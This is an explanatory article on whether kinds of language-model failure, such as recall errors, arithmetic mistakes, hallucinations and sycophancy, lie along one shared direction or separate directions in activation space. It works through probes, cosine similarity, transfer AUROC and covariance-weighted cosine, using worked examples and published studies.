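# Whether Model Failure Types Form Distinct Directions or One Shared Direction in Activation Space

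## What does it mean for a kind of failure to have a direction?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fail in different ways. A model can give the wrong birth year for a scientist, make an arithmetic mistake, summarize a document and include a detail that isn't in it, or agree with a user who is mistaken. The model produces long lists of numbers as it computes each output, and researchers often find that the lists behind wrong outputs differ measurably from those behind right ones. They disagree about whether the difference is the same for every kind of failure. Each list is also a point in a space with one dimension per entry, so the question is whether all kinds of failure lie in one common direction from the successes or each kind lies in its own direction.

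### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. It keeps one vector for each token position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers for that token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. For example, suppose the vector has only two numbers and the embedding is (1, 0). If the first layer adds (0, 2) and the second adds (1, −1), the vector is (1, 2) after the first layer and (2, 1) after the second. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position, so (1, 2) and (2, 1) are both activations.

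Real streams have hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A text of 200 tokens in a model with 32 layers yields 6,400 activations, so researchers have to choose which ones to study. Many choose those at the end of the text, because every layer can copy information from earlier positions to later ones, so the last position can draw on everything before it. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025), for instance, mostly uses activations from the token that ends the model's answer.

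### From labelled activations to a direction

Suppose a researcher has labelled a few hundred answers right or wrong and recorded one activation for each. The activations average (5, 3) for the wrong answers and (2, 2) for the right ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 1), and dividing that by its length, √10, gives a vector of length 1, about (0.95, 0.32). This vector is the difference-of-means direction, which points from the average success to the average failure.

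A linear probe starts from the same labelled activations but learns a weight for each number. Its score is the weighted sum plus a constant, and a fixed S-shaped function turns that score into a probability of failure. With weights (1, 3) and a constant of −11, the average failure scores 5 + 9 − 11 = 3, which becomes a probability of 95%. The average success scores −3, which becomes 5%.

The weights (1, 3) point somewhere other than the difference (3, 1), and that is no slip in the example. Say that within each group the first number varies a lot (variance 3) and the second very little (variance 1/3). The first number differs more between the groups but is also noisier, and the best linear classifier divides each difference by its variance: 3 ÷ 3 = 1, and 1 ÷ 1/3 = 3. In general, with $\delta$ for the difference of means and $\Sigma$ for the matrix of variances and covariances within the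 groups, the weights are

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta .$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, arrives at this same direction given unlimited data and equal covariance in both groups. So "the direction of a failure" can mean either the difference between the group means or the probe's weights. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built their directions from means because probe weights also cancel noise and don't necessarily point from one group to the other.

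Researchers usually report how well a direction or probe separates the groups as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random failure scores above a random success. If three failures score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three successes score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the failure scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Chance is 0.5. A value near 0 means that successes almost always score above failures, so the score still distinguishes the groups. In the two-number example, with bell-shaped groups, the difference of means reaches 0.91 and the probe weights 0.96. The gap can be wider in real activations. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compares factual with fabricated answers in three models and three datasets, and reports 0.834 from the difference of means alone against 0.952 from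 a full probe. Yet removing that single direction from the activations reduced detection to chance, even though the direction carried less than 3% of the variance.

Cosine similarity compares two directions by multiplying their vectors entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 1) and (1, 3), this gives 6 ÷ (√10 × √10) = 0.6. Identical directions give 1, perpendicular (or orthogonal) directions give 0, and opposite directions give −1. The two vectors here have a cosine of only 0.6 even though they describe the same failure in the same data. A cosine between two kinds of failure therefore means little unless both directions were computed with the same method. Some researchers prefer a covariance-weighted version, which weights each dimension by how much the data vary along it.

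### Six possible pictures

Take two kinds of failure, false recall and faulty arithmetic, and for the moment put the average success of both at the origin.

The simplest possibility is **one shared direction**. Suppose recall failures average (3, 0) and arithmetic failures average (2, 0). The cosine between the two shifts is 1, and a detector that flags any activation whose first number is above 1 catches the average failure of either kind.

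With **separate directions**, recall failures average (2, 0) and arithmetic failures average (0, 2), so the cosine between them is 0. A detector for recall failures uses only the first number, which is the same for arithmetic failures and successes. But the two numbers add up to 2 for either kind of failure and to 0 for a success, so the diagonal (1, 1) separates both kinds from successes. A researcher who trains a probe on both kinds, rather than on recall alone, will find this diagonal and may well call it a shared direction. If the shifts are opposite, say (2, 0) and (−2, 0), no direction ranks both kinds of failure above successes, because any direction that ranks recall failures above them ranks arithmetic failures below them.

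Each shift may instead have **a shared component plus a type-specific one**, which takes three dimensions to draw. Recall failures average (1, 2, 0) and arithmetic failures (1, 0, 2). The first number separates both kinds, yet the cosine is only 0.2, because the specific parts are larger than the common part. With (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) it rises to 0.8. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a structure of this sort in activations for true and false statements, which they approximate as

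$$a = \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P .$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average activation for topic $i$, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one (containing "not"). Going from false to true therefore changes the activation by $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular and equally long, these two changes are also perpendicular, and $t_G$ lies between them and separates true from false statements of both kinds.

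Rotating that drawing by 45 degrees turns it into the picture of two separate directions, including the diagonal. With only two types, we can't tell from the averages which description is right. Bürger and colleagues chose theirs because of results from further statement types. Numerical comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separate along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$.

Failures might also form **separate clusters**, groups of points with empty space between them. For example, recall failures might lie within half a unit of (6, 1) and arithmetic failures within half a unit of (1, 6). These coordinates alone don't determine a direction of failure, because that also depends on where the successes lie.

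Failures could differ from successes in **vector length** instead of direction. If successes lie at (4, 0), (0, 4), (−4, 0) and (0, −4), and failures lie halfway between those points and the origin, both groups average (0, 0). The difference of means is then zero and every linear direction has an AUROC of 0.5, but length separates the groups perfectly. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (Korun, 2026) reports a weak example of this in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Prompts full of technical combinations that the model had almost certainly never encountered produced final-layer vectors with an average length of 237, against 246 for near-empty prompts and 244 for ambiguous ones. They had the shortest vectors in 19 of 20 runs, but with 15 prompts per group, the gap was statistically significant in at most four runs. The study also compared only prompts meant to induce different failures, with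 no correct answers as a baseline.

Finally, there may be **no linear structure**. If successes lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and failures at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both groups have the same average, every point is the same distance from the origin, and no straight line separates the groups. A rule that checks whether the two coordinates have the same sign still separates them. In a worse case, the groups overlap and no rule separates them. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) attributes the failure of truth directions on harder tasks to activations that "remain highly entangled".

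### Clusters and directions

A direction describes how the activations of failures differ from those of comparable successes. We cannot infer it from clusters, which are groups of activations that lie near one another, or the reverse.

In the earlier example, recall failures clump at (6, 1) and arithmetic failures at (1, 6). If recall successes average (5, 1) and arithmetic successes average (0, 6), both kinds of failure differ from their successes by (1, 0). The cosine between the two shifts is then 1, even though a plot of the failures shows two distant clumps, one per topic. If arithmetic successes instead average (1, 5), the arithmetic shift becomes (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the recall shift, although the failures haven't moved.

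Plots of real activations look like this. Azizian and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the activations behind answers from seven question sets. Biology and mathematics each formed a separate cluster, and the split between right and wrong answers was secondary. They suggest that this clustering is probably why even elaborate probes fail to transfer between tasks. The clusters alone don't establish that, because in the formula from Bürger and colleagues, each topic's average $\mu_i$ can be arbitrarily far from the others while truth still moves every topic along the same two vectors. A fixed threshold does fail when the clusters are far apart. A threshold of 5.5 on the first number sorts the recall answers correctly but misses every arithmetic failure, because those are near 1. Subtracting each topic's average first, as Bürger and colleagues did in their initial tests, removes the problem.

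One cluster can also contain several error directions. Suppose successes scatter around the origin with a standard deviation of 1, recall failures around (0.5, 0), and arithmetic failures around (0, 0.5). The three groups form a single blob on a plot, but averaging a few thousand examples of each clearly separates them, and the shifts from the success average to the two failure averages are at right angles. Some clusters are unrelated to error. In the smallest LLaMA-2 model that Marks and Tegmark examined, comparisons between numbers grouped by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared in them.

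### Where the question came from

The question grew out of research on truth. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models from Meta short statements about cities, translations and the sizes of numbers, and recorded the activation at the closing full stop. In the larger models, true statements separated from false ones along a linear direction, and the directions for different datasets aligned "often, but not always". For "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, the directions from false to true were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but similar in the 70-billion-parameter one. Marks and Tegmark also added these directions to the activations while the model ran, to test whether it would label false translations as true. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is full success, the difference between the mean activations of true and false city statements scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter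 model, while the direction found by logistic regression on the same statements scored 0.13.

However, the researchers wrote those statements and the model only read them. Marks and Tegmark explicitly did not address whether a model answers questions correctly, so finding a truth direction does not yet establish a failure direction. Researchers who later studied question answering and other tasks disagreed about whether such directions transfer, meaning whether a probe trained on one dataset works on another. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained on more than 40 datasets and concluded that a universal boundary between correct and incorrect may exist. Azizian and colleagues concluded that the boundaries are specific to particular tasks. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general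 and narrow directions coexist. The question is still open, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports good transfer in a Llama model but poor transfer in Gemma and Qwen.

Whether kinds of failure share a direction affects how much work it takes to catch and correct them. If they do, a probe trained on trivia, where answers are easy to check, would also flag bad reasoning or flattery, which are harder to check, and adding one vector during a run might correct several faults at once. If the directions are separate, each kind of failure needs its own labelled examples, and a kind for which nobody has collected examples can go undetected. A direction that detects errors may also fail to correct them. Ying and colleagues extracted a general direction that distinguished true from false in all their domains, but steering a model along it on factual questions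 slightly weakened the model's preference for the correct answer, while most of the narrow directions slightly strengthened it.

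## How are failures sorted into types and turned into data?

Researchers have to choose how to sort wrong answers into types. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Mistral model that correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean under one prompt but put it in the Pacific under another. A researcher who sorts failures by dataset would call the second answer a trivia error, while one who sorts by cause would call it an error despite knowledge. A researcher who sorts by how often errors recur would have to ask the question many more times before classifying it. Each method groups the failures differently, so the same model can yield different directions.

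### Types defined by task

The easiest method is to assign failure types by dataset, so wrong answers to trivia questions count as recall failures and wrong answers to word problems count as reasoning failures. Orgad, Toker and colleagues did this with ten datasets in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), including TriviaQA (trivia questions), Winobias (which of two people a pronoun refers to), a set of mathematics problems, and film reviews to label as positive or negative. Four Mistral and Llama models gave free-form answers, which the researchers marked against a reference.

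They then trained linear probes on the token that carries the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On the mathematics problems, a probe for one Mistral model reached an AUROC of 0.92 at that token but only 0.74 at the last token of the response.

Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on the other nine datasets and reported either the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC, whichever was larger. This counts a reversed signal as a success and means no score can fall below 0.5. Most scores were above 0.5, but that is weaker evidence of transfer than it would be with the ordinary AUROC. They also compared the probes with a simple baseline, the model's lowest raw score for any token in its answer. Across datasets, the probes rarely beat this baseline except between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. They concluded that models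 have several skill-specific notions of truth. But datasets that demand different skills also differ in topic, wording and answer format, and any of these could stop a probe from transferring.

### Types defined by cause

A researcher with a theory of why models err can write prompts meant to cause each kind of error. To separate errors caused by ignorance from errors made despite knowing the answer, Simhi and colleagues asked a model each question six times with a neutral prompt. They labelled the question as ignorance if the model never answered correctly, treated the answer as known if it was right all six times, and dropped the rest.

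They then asked the known questions again under four prompts, which ranged from a plea for entirely factual answers to a list of questions with false answers already filled in. Any wrong answer counted as an error despite knowledge. Such errors occurred on 4% to 24% of the known questions, depending on the model, dataset and prompt. Even the prompt that asked for factual answers produced them on 4% to 12%.

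Linear classifiers trained on the activations distinguished ignorance, error despite knowledge and correct answers well above chance. Adding an instruction to be factual corrected 9% to 51% of the errors despite knowledge but only 1% to 3% of the errors from ignorance. Some of that gap comes from how ignorance was defined, since a question counted as ignorance only if the model had already failed it six times.

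Both types here come from the same dataset, which is an advantage, but their questions still differ. A model is more likely to be ignorant of obscure things, so a classifier could pick out ignorance by recognising obscure questions, without any information about how the error arose. A prompt also may not cause the failure it was written for. Korun's GPT-2 experiments, for example, label each output by which of three kinds of prompt the model received, regardless of what caused the output.

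### Types defined by repeated sampling

Researchers can sort failures by sampling several answers to each question, without a theory of what causes the failures. Orgad and colleagues drew 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1, where the model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities. They sorted the questions by the mix of answers and trained a probe for each category to distinguish it from the others.

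| Category | Rule over 30 answers | AUROC, range over four models |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | Declines in at least half | 0.85–0.88 |
| Consistently correct | Right in at least half | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | Gives the same wrong answer in at least half | 0.59–0.67 |
| Two competing | Right answer and a wrong one at least 5 times each, with counts at most 5 apart | 0.61–0.68 |
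| Many answers | More than 10 different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

For instance, a Mistral model was asked repeatedly which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. It answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct "Blaenavon" once, so the question is classed as consistently incorrect. The categories cover 96% of that model's TriviaQA errors and overlap by design. In one published example of two competing answers, 15 answers give the right letter of the alphabet and 15 give a wrong one, so by the stated rules the question is also both consistently correct and consistently incorrect.

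Orgad and colleagues take the results as evidence that activations encode fine-grained information about errors, but the table supports a narrower reading. Detecting "consistently correct" is close to detecting correctness, and detecting "many answers" is close to detecting plain uncertainty. The probes poorly predict the categories that look most like distinct kinds of error, a stable false belief and a tie between two answers.

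Stable errors were easier to predict on Winobias, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. But each Winobias question has only two candidates, so "consistently incorrect" is almost the opposite of "consistently correct". A single correctness signal could predict both, which would fit with their AUROCs being within 0.05 of each other for every model.

These categories also describe questions rather than individual answers, and each probe separates one category from a mixture of the others. The probes can still be useful, but so trained, their weights are not directions from comparable successes to failures of one type. For multi-step reasoning, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) resamples from every step of a written solution, so the type describes that particular solution.

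The cause of an error can be unclear even when a model repeats it every time. If a model is given a retrieved passage and produces the same wrong answer six times, the passage may have caused the error, or the model may have been unable to answer correctly even without it. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) separates these cases by repeating the question without the passage, and labels the error as context distraction only if the model then strongly favours the right answer.

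### Types discovered from the data

All three methods need someone to decide on the types in advance. Older research on image classifiers tried to find types automatically. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) recorded which held-out images a trained classifier got wrong. For each class, they trained a support vector machine, a kind of linear classifier, to predict those mistakes. The failure direction is the vector perpendicular to its boundary, and images far along that direction show what the mistakes have in common.

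The first test of the method used a deliberately planted flaw. A model learned to label faces as old or young from data in which most old faces were men and most young faces were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely errors. On ordinary data, the method flagged white cats on grass as hard to classify. Among chest X-rays of patients without fluid around the lungs, images taken from front to back, a position often used for patients too ill to stand, made up 38% of the total but 55% of the model's errors and 60% of the images flagged.

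This method can't settle how many directions there are, because it fits one linear classifier per class and so returns one direction per class whatever the data look like. Jain and colleagues say that it finds only the most prominent failure. They also represented each image with CLIP, a separate model that maps pictures and captions to the same space, instead of using the model under study, because a model that has memorised its few training photographs of old women may represent new ones quite differently. Their directions therefore describe which inputs cause errors, not how the model's internal state changes when it makes one.

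### Errors a model makes and errors written for it

Collecting enough examples of each failure type is slow if researchers wait for the model to make the mistakes. They can instead write the mistakes and run the model on that text, a technique called teacher forcing. The model then computes activations for every token as if it had produced the text.

CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, tested whether errors a model makes itself are interchangeable with errors introduced by editing. For the first kind, annotators marked unsupported claims in a LLaMA-2 model's news summaries, dialogue replies and restaurant descriptions. For the second, the researchers collected examples in which people or software had edited a good text or its source so that the two no longer agreed. They scored probes by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines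 the share of failures caught with the share of flagged cases that are real failures.

| Task | Own errors → own errors | Written → own | Own → written | Written → written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Dialogue replies | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The arrows run from training data to test data. Written errors were the easiest to detect and the least useful for training. A probe trained on them scored 0.71 on restaurant descriptions, exactly what random guessing scores when it flags errors at the best possible rate. The drop to 0.17 on summaries may be due to labelling, since different teams labelled the two sets under different instructions.

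Researchers who write the errors themselves can control what is wrong with each one. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) started from correct statements such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438" and changed one property at a time. They altered the number (incorrectness), inserted a word such as "maybe" (low confidence), swapped the question (irrelevance), repeated the response with conflicting answers (incoherence), or cut it short (incompleteness). They did this for multiplication, historical dates and word counting, ran the results through a Llama model, and computed three statistics used as hallucination detectors. The two most relevant here are the hidden score, which is roughly the volume that a response's activations span, and matrix entropy, which measures how evenly those activations spread over different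 directions.

The statistics responded to different faults. With the three subjects pooled, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.94 for irrelevance and 0.03 for incoherence, so no single threshold on it catches both. Matrix entropy had an AUROC of 1.00 for incoherence and 0.39 for incompleteness. These results suggest that the faults leave different traces, but because each statistic is a single number, they don't show whether those traces lie along different directions.

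The five properties also overlap, despite their distinct names. The strongest version of "low confidence" inserts the word "not", which makes a correct statement false. The incoherent responses also contain wrong answers and are up to four times as long.

Who writes the false answers might also matter. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) studied this with sentence encoders, which are separate models that turn a whole text into one vector. It measured directions from a question's vector to an answer's vector and did not use the activations of the model that erred. An earlier version of the paper reported that machine-written false answers gave nearly orthogonal directions in different domains (mean cosine −0.07), while human confabulations, meaning answers that people made up when they didn't know, gave one global direction (AUROC 0.96). If that held for activations,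 some of the evidence for separate directions could be a side effect of using machine-written errors.

The May 2026 revision reports neither number. It still states that a common direction exists and transfers between subjects when confabulations clearly differ in meaning from good answers, but that it fails to transfer when the data carry traces of machine writing. For the new evidence, one non-expert wrote false answers from memory to 212 questions in nine domains, and a language model wrote false answers to the same questions. Marín then checked how often the question's vector was closer to the correct answer than to the false one, which would happen half the time by chance. Depending on the encoder, the rate was 69% to 78% for the human answers and 73% to 76% for the machine's. It was 88% to 97% on HaluEval, a benchmark of machine-written false answers to other questions.

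Marín attributes the high HaluEval scores to traces left by instructing a model to fabricate. That explanation fits poorly with the 212 machine-written answers, which also came from such an instruction but were about as hard to detect as human-written answers to the same questions. The comparison measures how close an answer is to its question, so it neither confirms nor refutes the earlier result about directions.

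### One dataset per type

The same problem affects many comparisons between failure types. If all the recall failures come from a trivia set and all the reasoning failures from a mathematics set, every difference between the types is also a difference between the datasets. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States* (2026) found this problem in probes for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. One of its datasets offered two answer choices and the others four, so a probe could tell them apart without any information about reasoning. The paper recommends reporting a probe's accuracy at predicting the source dataset alongside its accuracy at predicting the type. If the two are equal, the probe may be detecting the source.

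Differences between datasets can affect a score more than whether the answer is wrong. Yeats and colleagues found that the hidden score detected large multiplication errors with an AUROC of 0.92, but the AUROC fell to 0.57 when they pooled the three subjects. They then compared each response with copies that differed only in the answer, which was off by 1, 2 or 5. For the smallest errors, this raised the pooled AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) uses four label classes instead of two to try to remove dataset-specific cues.

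A crossed design addresses the problem by collecting every failure type from every dataset. For example, the datasets could be history and chemistry questions with numeric answers. "In what year did Constantinople fall?" tests recall, and "How many years separate 1453 and 1492?" tests arithmetic. Chemistry questions can likewise test recall of atomic numbers or calculation of masses. The researcher computes the difference of means for each of the four combinations of subject and failure type. The table gives these differences for two imaginary models.

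| Failures | Shift if only the dataset matters | Shift if only the type matters |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, history | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Arithmetic, chemistry | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Recall, chemistry | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Arithmetic, history | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |

A study with one dataset per type sees only the first two rows, where the models are identical. It finds a cosine of 0 and reports separate directions for recall and arithmetic, which is wrong for the first model. The other two rows settle the matter. In general, the shift for type $t$ in dataset $d$ is

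$$\delta_{t,d} = g + a_t + b_d + c_{t,d},$$

where $g$ is common to all cells, $a_t$ depends on the type, $b_d$ on the dataset, and $c_{t,d}$ is whatever is peculiar to the combination. Each of the last three terms averages to zero over types and over datasets. With one dataset per type, $a_t$ and $b_d$ only ever appear as a sum. In both imaginary models $g$ is (1, 1), the diagonal that separates every kind of failure from success.

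The same four cells allow a fairer test of transfer. Researchers can train a probe on recall failures in history, then test it on recall failures in chemistry, which changes only the dataset, and on arithmetic failures in history, which changes only the failure type.

Some failure types are hard to separate from the wording of the response. A refusal uses different words from an answer, whatever the question, so a probe applied to the response's activations could identify refusals by their wording alone. Applying the probe at the last token of the prompt avoids this problem because the model hasn't written anything yet. But the activation at that token is the same for every answer sampled from the prompt, so the probe can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

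## Which measurements can tell one direction from several?

Suppose a researcher has computed one direction for recall failures and another for arithmetic failures. Several measurements can help determine whether the two directions are the same, but these measurements can give conflicting results on the same activations. In a worked example below, the cosine between the directions for two kinds of failure is −0.92, 0.6 or 0.995, depending on which vectors the researcher compares and how.

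### Cosine similarity

The simplest measurement is the cosine similarity introduced earlier, which for two directions $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The cosine between $u$ and $v$ is informative only if they are shifts from a baseline, not average activations. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, gave a Gemma model 948 descriptions of social pressure and told it to respond as one of four characters. Three of the characters agree with people too readily, out of warmth, a wish for approval or fear of conflict, and the fourth is balanced and honest. The average activations of the three agreeable characters had pairwise cosines of about 0.99, because they all reflect the same 948 situations. Subtracting the balanced character's activation for each situation lowered the cosines to between 0.63 and 0.87.

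A cosine of 0.63 is weaker evidence of a shared direction than it seems, because subtracting the same baseline from several averages makes the resulting shifts point in similar directions even if the averages have nothing in common. If all four characters' averages were equally far apart, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron, the three shifts from the balanced character would have cosines of 0.5 with each other.

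Plain cosine also counts every dimension equally, although activations barely vary along most of them. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively occupy fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions in a Llama model. A probe's weights on the remaining dimensions hardly affect its scores but can largely determine its cosine with another probe. Two probes that rank activations almost identically can therefore have a cosine near zero.

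### The transfer matrix

A more direct test is transfer from one type of failure to another. Measuring it for every pair of types gives a table of AUROCs, with the entry for training on A and testing on B equal to

$$T_{A\to B}=P\left(w_A^\top x_{\text{fail}} > w_A^\top x_{\text{success}}\right),$$

where $w_A$ is the probe and the two activations are a random failure and a random success of type B. A low entry may only mean that type B is hard to detect, so the natural comparison is with a probe trained on B itself. Azizian and colleagues subtracted that probe's AUROC from each entry. The resulting differences had a correlation of 0.59 with the plain cosines between the probes, so cosine accounted for only about 35% of the variation in transfer.

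AUROC depends only on how scores are ranked, so it doesn't change if all of type B's scores move up or down together, but accuracy does. Jain, Yost and Abdullah trained classifiers to identify the three kinds of agreeableness, which initially transferred poorly between prompts with character descriptions and prompts without them. The descriptions had shifted all the activations by the same amount, and removing this shift raised accuracy to 82%.

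A high score can be misleading if something else accompanies failure in both datasets. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) examines this with answers that a model also judged for itself. It computes a correctness direction on one subject, such as mathematics, and tests it on another, such as films, using only cases where the model's judgement was mistaken. In all eight transfer conditions, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. For one Qwen model, this happened in 72% of pairs when the direction came from mathematics. The direction followed the model's judgement more closely than correctness, even though it was computed from correctness labels alone. A random direction may also score above 0.5, and in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), random directions averaged 0.60.

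Chance-level transfer is also ambiguous. It shows that the best direction for detecting A doesn't detect B, but another direction may detect both, like the diagonal in the earlier picture of separate directions.

### Covariance-weighted cosine

The formula for the weighted version of cosine similarity is

$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v)=\frac{u^\top\Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This is simply the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same activations.

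If each activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers with variances 100 and 1, probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a plain cosine of (1 − 25) ÷ 26 = −0.92, so they look almost opposite. Their weighted cosine is (100 − 25) ÷ (100 + 25) = 0.6. The first number contributes a standard deviation of 10 to each probe's score, while the second contributes only 5, even with five times the weight. Both scores therefore mostly follow the first number and usually rise and fall together.

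The differences of means behind these probes give yet another answer, a plain cosine of 0.995. If 100 and 1 are the variances within each group, the best probe is $w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, so $\delta=\Sigma w$, and the two differences are proportional to (100, 5) and (100, −5). A researcher comparing differences of means would therefore report one shared direction, while one comparing probe weights would report nearly opposite directions. Both would get 0.6 if the first weighted the cosine by the inverse covariance, $\Sigma^{-1}$, and the second weighted it by $\Sigma$.

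Ying and colleagues tested weighted cosine on pairs of truth and lying datasets, training a probe on one dataset and testing it on the other. A straight-line fit from weighted cosine to transfer AUROC accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for plain cosine.

### Why weighted cosine predicts transfer

An idealised case shows where the relationship comes from. Suppose the failures and successes of type B both follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance $\Sigma$, and their means differ by $\delta_B$. Draw one failure and one success at random and score both with the probe from type A. The difference between their scores has mean $w_A^\top\delta_B$ and variance $2\,w_A^\top\Sigma w_A$. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

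$$T_{A\to B}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_A^\top\delta_B}{\sqrt{2\,w_A^\top\Sigma w_A}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

Now let $w_B=\Sigma^{-1}\delta_B$ be the best probe for type B, which means that $\delta_B=\Sigma w_B$. The numerator becomes $w_A^\top\Sigma w_B$. By the definition of the weighted cosine $c$, this equals $c\,\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma w_B}$. The first root cancels against the denominator. The second is $D=\sqrt{\delta_B^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta_B}$, the distance between B's two groups in standard deviations along their best direction. That leaves

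$$T_{A\to B}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{cD}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

With D = 2.5, type B's own probe (c = 1) has an AUROC of about 0.96. The AUROC falls to about 0.86 for a probe with c = 0.6, 0.5 for c = 0, and 0.14 for c = −0.6. By the same formula, if types A and B have a weighted cosine of 0 and D = 2.5 for each, a compromise probe halfway between theirs has c = 0.71 with both and detects each with an AUROC of 0.89. With five mutually perpendicular types, the equivalent probe still reaches 0.79 on each.

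This formula gives an S-shaped curve, but Ying and colleagues found a straight line. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) explains why. The original experiment used the covariance of all the test data, which includes the gap between failures and successes, while the derivation above uses the covariance within each group. Including the gap raises intermediate cosines (0.6 becomes 0.77 when D = 2.5), which nearly cancels the S-shape. On the same data, switching to the within-group covariance lowered R² from 0.98 to 0.83. Using differences of means instead of fitted probes lowered it to 0.79.

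Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte repeated the comparison in eight settings that varied the model, the layer and the subject of the datasets. Weighted cosine had an R² of at least 0.93 in every setting, while plain cosine ranged from 0.06 to 0.72. When they used only the variance of each dimension and ignored the correlations between dimensions, R² fell to at most 0.72, and almost to zero for a set of general language tasks, so the full covariance matrix is necessary.

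Those results come from easy classification problems, where a dataset's own probe always had an AUROC above 0.95. In simulations with D between 0.1 and 2, each task followed a line with a different slope, and a single line fitted to all the tasks had an R² of only 0.67. Many failures are that hard to detect. For example, Orgad and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67 for consistently repeated trivia errors, which would correspond to a D of about 0.3 to 0.6.

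Computing the weighted cosine also requires labelled examples of type B, and a researcher who has those can measure transfer directly. The weighted cosine is therefore mainly useful for explaining transfer results. When the two measurements agree, they provide little more evidence than either one alone.

### Singular values of the stacked directions

Five failure types have ten pairwise cosines, which singular value decomposition can summarize in a few numbers. The researcher scales each of the $k$ directions to length 1 and stacks them as the rows of a matrix $M$. The decomposition finds perpendicular components, starting with the one along which the directions have the largest total squared projection. That total is the first squared singular value, and dividing it by $k$ gives the component's share of the directions' total squared length.

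The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of $MM^\top$, which is the table of pairwise cosines with ones on the diagonal. If every pair has the same cosine $c\geq 0$, each row of the table adds up to $1+(k-1)c$. This sum is the largest eigenvalue, so the first component's share is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)c}{k}.$$

For five directions with c = 0.12, the first component's share is 0.30, compared with 0.20 for five perpendicular directions and 1 for five identical ones. Each of the five directions then has a cosine of 0.54 with the first component, so weak similarity between pairs can add up to a substantial common part.

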